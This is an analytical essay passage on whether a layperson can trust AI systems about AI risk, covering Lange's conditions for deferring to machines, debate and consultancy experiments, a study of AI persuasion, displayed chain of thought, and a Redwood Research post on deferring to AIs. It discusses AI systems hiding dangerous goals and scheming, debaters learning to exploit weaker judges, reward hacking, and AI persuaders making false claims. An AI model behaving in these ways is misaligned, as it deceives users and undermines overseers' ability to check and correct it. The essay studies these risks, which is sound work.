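A layperson who can't choose between her human advisers may put the question to an AI system. Its training data will include more writing about AI risk than any person could read. She can also ask it the same question fifty times in different words, or start a new conversation and ask for the opposite case, which no human adviser would tolerate. But the system comes from a company that sells AI, and it is an example of the technology she is asking about.

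### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers, including Goldman, think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. Others require only that it be better placed than the layperson to supply reliable knowledge. Lange prefers the weaker requirement, because some AI systems already give reliable advice much as human specialists do. If a definition of authority excludes such systems for lacking beliefs, he counts that against the definition. The layperson can ignore this dispute, because a source can have a likelihood ratio without having beliefs, as a medical test does.

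Lange then applies preemption to machines, so that users would replace their own reasons with the output of a reliable system. He thinks three standard objections to preemption become stronger:

- An authority may have missed something. People can usually tell that a human expert is fallible, but software that keeps beating experts can seem infallible, so users assume that it has already allowed for whatever they know.
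- Preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. An AI system may also select what its users read without their noticing, and Lange thinks it lacks the hesitation and incoherence that can give a bad human authority away.
- Preemption makes people give up their own grounds. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for a bare diagnosis from a machine gets no new reasons in return.

The points about hesitation and missing reasons apply more to image-reading software than to the chatbots of 2026. A chatbot will give pages of reasons, its answers are often hedged, and a user who asks twice may get contradictory answers. She can also add anything she thinks it left out and ask again, as Lange suggests. Users may still trust a chatbot too much, because a long, fluent answer can make it seem more reliable than it is.

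### Lange's four conditions

Lange therefore recommends a version of the total-evidence view. Users should normally defer to a system that has proved itself, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There are signs that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
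- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Suppose a hospital has tested a system on thousands of adult chest scans. A doctor following Lange would normally accept its verdict. She would hesitate if the patient was a child, if the system had been missing one type of tumour, if an experienced radiologist disagreed, or if the patient had just told her something a scan could not show.

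When someone asks an AI system how dangerous AI is, at least two of these conditions hold. Nobody has validated any system's forecasts of existential catastrophe, because there are no past cases to test them on. At most, developers could validate a system's forecasts on narrower questions, such as how well AI will do on a given test next year. Comparable authorities also disagree, with well-informed people giving estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100. Agreement among several AI systems would add little if they had all learned from much the same writing, as with the ten people who copied one adviser.

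The condition about bias probably holds too, because an AI company has a stake in what its product tells people about AI and controls how the product is trained. As with the company's own statements, the bias could be towards reassurance or alarm. Lange suggests that machines may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That is plausible for a system that reads scans, but less so for one asked about AI risk.

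The condition about missed evidence matters least for most laypeople, because little of what they know about AI is unpublished, but it matters a great deal for the AI company employee with the unpublished test result.

On Lange's account, then, the layperson should not defer to an AI system about AI risk. Lange would probably accept this, since he thinks few current systems easily meet his standard even in less difficult fields. But the same conditions rule out deference to almost every human adviser on the subject. She also can't use them to decide what to do with an answer she shouldn't defer to. Lange describes an AI system's output as one reason to weigh with others, but his rule covers only whether to defer.

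She has to go back to the likelihood ratio, which raises a problem specific to machines. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, that may be because systems like this one have dangerous goals and hide them, and such a system would tell her there was little to worry about.

Suppose an honest system would behave like the adviser in the original example, warning her 90% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 30% of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that if catastrophe is coming, there is an even chance that this system is hiding its goals and will always reassure her. Its reassurance should then lower her credence from 10% to only 8%, compared with 1.6% if she knew the system was honest. A warning should raise her credence from 10% to 14%, compared with 25% for a system she knew was honest. The even chance is only illustrative. Someone who thinks hidden goals are very unlikely can trust the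 system more, but she can't settle how likely they are by asking the system.

### Two machines and a weaker judge

Instead of trusting one system, people could have two argue against each other. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Each debater can help the judge by pointing out errors in the other's argument. For example, a pupil who can't spot the error in the false proof that 2 = 1 may see it as soon as someone points to the line that divides by zero. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is true, companies could use debate to train systems on questions too hard for their own staff to mark.

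Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. In many experiments, the researchers assign that answer, which is wrong half the time.

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. This helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the text. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters passing on facts, not from judges getting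 better at checking arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical developments that few non-experts know well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and then chose again. One pair of statements was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely explored the idea. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI models as judges. The table gives some of the results:

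| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One advocate | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, voting | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

In the groups, more confident voters' votes counted for more. Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debates could be due to chance, but Gemma's could not.

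These results support debate less strongly than the paper's title suggests. People who read debates improved by 16 percentage points, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates and 80 judged a single advocate. With groups that small, the gap between their final scores of 58% and 49% could easily be due to chance.

Even if the 58% figure is right, it doesn't much help someone decide what to believe. If a layperson judged debates about AI catastrophe that reliably and sided with the alarmed debater, her verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That should raise her probability of catastrophe only from 10% to 13%.

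She could do better by considering how confident she was in her verdict. In the experiment, just over a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and 75% of them were right. A verdict that reliable has a ratio of 3 and would bring her estimate to 25%, as the original adviser's warning did. But the experiment used questions with known answers, and confidence may be a worse guide on a question about the future.

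### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a stronger model helps a weaker judge. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic can agree or disagree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They tried five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. In three, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

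The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. For example, a critic might name an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised what it had said. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense, because a judge who accepts a critic's objections without checking them is still relying on authority.

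They also found that the critic's opening objection provided almost all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A layperson could do something similar by asking one system a question about AI risk, asking a second system for its strongest objection to the answer, and checking that objection herself. This would work for a claim such as "no AI system has ever tried to avoid being shut down", because she can look for reports of an attempt, but not for "a much more capable system would try", which neither she nor the second system can check.

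Debate may be more useful for training AI models than as a source of advice. When one AI model grades another's answers during training, the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its grades keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate prevented this, apparently because an opponent had an incentive to expose the tricks. Accuracy still levelled off lower than it did in training with known answers. The paper leaves open whether the benefit would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as how dangerous AI is.

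There is also evidence that debate becomes less reliable as debaters get stronger. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge even as they became more accurate at mathematics. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that compared several ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate did best, but every method failed more often as the system became more capable. If this continues, debate will be least reliable for the most capable systems, whose reasoning people most need help judging.

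### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

Someone who asks a chatbot about AI risk ordinarily reads its answer without hearing from an opponent. That puts them in much the same position as the judges who heard one advocate, and AI systems are now very good advocates.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI system tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. Ordinary people raised their partners' agreement by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, elite debaters by about 8, and AI systems by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, and they had been paid to prepare on topics they chose. No human persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI average. In a separate test, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to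 a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

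Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims listeners heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The AI systems in this study argued for whatever positions they were given. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. A layperson whose estimate moves from 10% to 60% after an evening talking to a chatbot should therefore distrust the change as much as Alexander distrusted the cranks who persuaded him.

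As a precaution, a layperson can ask for three claims instead of thirty and check those three, or have a second system argue the other side at equal length. She can also wait. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People forget good arguments too, so if she waits, she should keep a note of the claims that held up.

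Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, so the study doesn't show that AI systems are worse informants than people. The participants were also talking to strangers about policy, and someone who already distrusts AI companies might be harder to persuade about AI.

### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems now write out steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Users often see these steps, or a summary of them, phrased as though a person were thinking aloud. The steps can make the answers more accurate, but they may not reflect how the system reached them.

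Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text resembling deliberation encourages people to defer for bad reasons. It leads users to picture a mind at work. That alone doesn't make them defer, since we wouldn't ask just anyone who can think to calculate a dose of medicine. But users also tend to assume that computers are precise and objective. If they combine the two ideas, they may treat the system as an expert who has thought the matter through.

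Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say that displayed reasoning need not increase deference. Their best evidence comes from medicine and concerns explanations in general. Studies they cite found that explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, the software's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the software uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

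Anyone who accepts Vinge's principle expects a more capable thinker to surprise them, so when an AI system seems wrong, it is natural to think, "It must know something I don't." That is reasonable only if the system has a record of being right when it seemed wrong. The participants mistook an error for a sign of deeper understanding.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking AI systems to give reasons for their answers. They compare these systems to drugs, which doctors can prescribe without knowing how they work because good trials show that they are effective. This advice is sensible for a diagnostic tool that has been tested in a trial, but nobody can run a trial on forecasts of extinction. A layperson who followed the advice here would have only a number, with no track record to judge it by.

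She should ask for reasons, but evaluate them only as arguments. If a chatbot's answer cites a safety test that covered only short tasks, she can look up the test and judge the point for herself, whether or not it played any part in producing the answer. She shouldn't take a careful-looking chain of steps as a sign that careful reasoning produced the answer.

### Handing over judgements that nobody can check

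*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a much greater act of trust, in which people let AI systems do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making the strategic decisions. The post discusses what would have to be true of the systems before people did this. Its author thinks that people may have to do it if progress is very fast, but would much prefer to have more time.

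A system would have to meet several requirements:

- It isn't scheming, which means secretly working towards goals of its own while appearing to cooperate.
- It tries to serve people's interests even on huge, vague tasks where nobody can check the result.
- It has good judgement on questions that provide little or no feedback. It should be well calibrated, open-minded and free of motivated reasoning.
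- It lets people correct it or shut it down.
- It stays this way through the equivalent of decades of work, with thousands of copies running at once, and the copies don't talk one another into delusions.

The list does not include being cleverer than people. The post suggests aiming for roughly the ability and judgement of the best human experts, and it advises against deferring to anything much more capable, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder for people to oversee. Greater ability is normally a reason to defer more to a human adviser, but it can be a reason to defer less to an AI system because it also makes deception harder to detect.

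The hardest part is testing judgement on questions without known answers. One proposal is to train a system without the later research in a substitute subject that people understand well, such as string theory, and see whether it makes sensible progress by itself. Developers could also ask it to reproduce unpublished conceptual research, which it couldn't have learned in training. Another idea is to deliberately weaken human supervision during training and measure how much worse the system behaves on tasks that people can still check. If its behaviour barely changes, developers have some reason to hope that it will also behave well on tasks too hard for anyone to supervise.

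People might even be able to test ways of reasoning by building AI systems that weigh evidence differently and seeing which would have made the best forecasts in the past. They can rarely test one another's reasoning this way. The results would bear directly on the dispute between sceptics and worried experts over how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The post concedes that it might be hard to find past questions similar enough to the ones that matter.

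According to the post, these tests would provide evidence, but not much assurance. In some fields, people need many months or years to check several years' worth of work. We would also learn little from the tests about a schemer, which would behave well whenever it suspected a test. The post therefore mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately. A layperson who asks an AI system how dangerous AI is can't assume this, because whether such systems scheme is part of what she wants to know. She needs evidence about that from people who have examined the system, not from the system itself.

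One objection is that AI safety researchers disagree enormously, which suggests that good judgement on this subject is very hard for people or machines to achieve. The post's author replies that a system with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers would probably be good enough, even though they disagree with one another. Worse judgement might make the work several times slower, but experiments would settle many disputes, and human researchers doing the same work would face the same problem.

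The comparison with human researchers is fair, but the rest of the reply is too optimistic. The post names, among others, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems. They would probably disagree about whether to build a more powerful system next, and if that system turned out to be dangerous, there might be no later experiment to show which of them was right.
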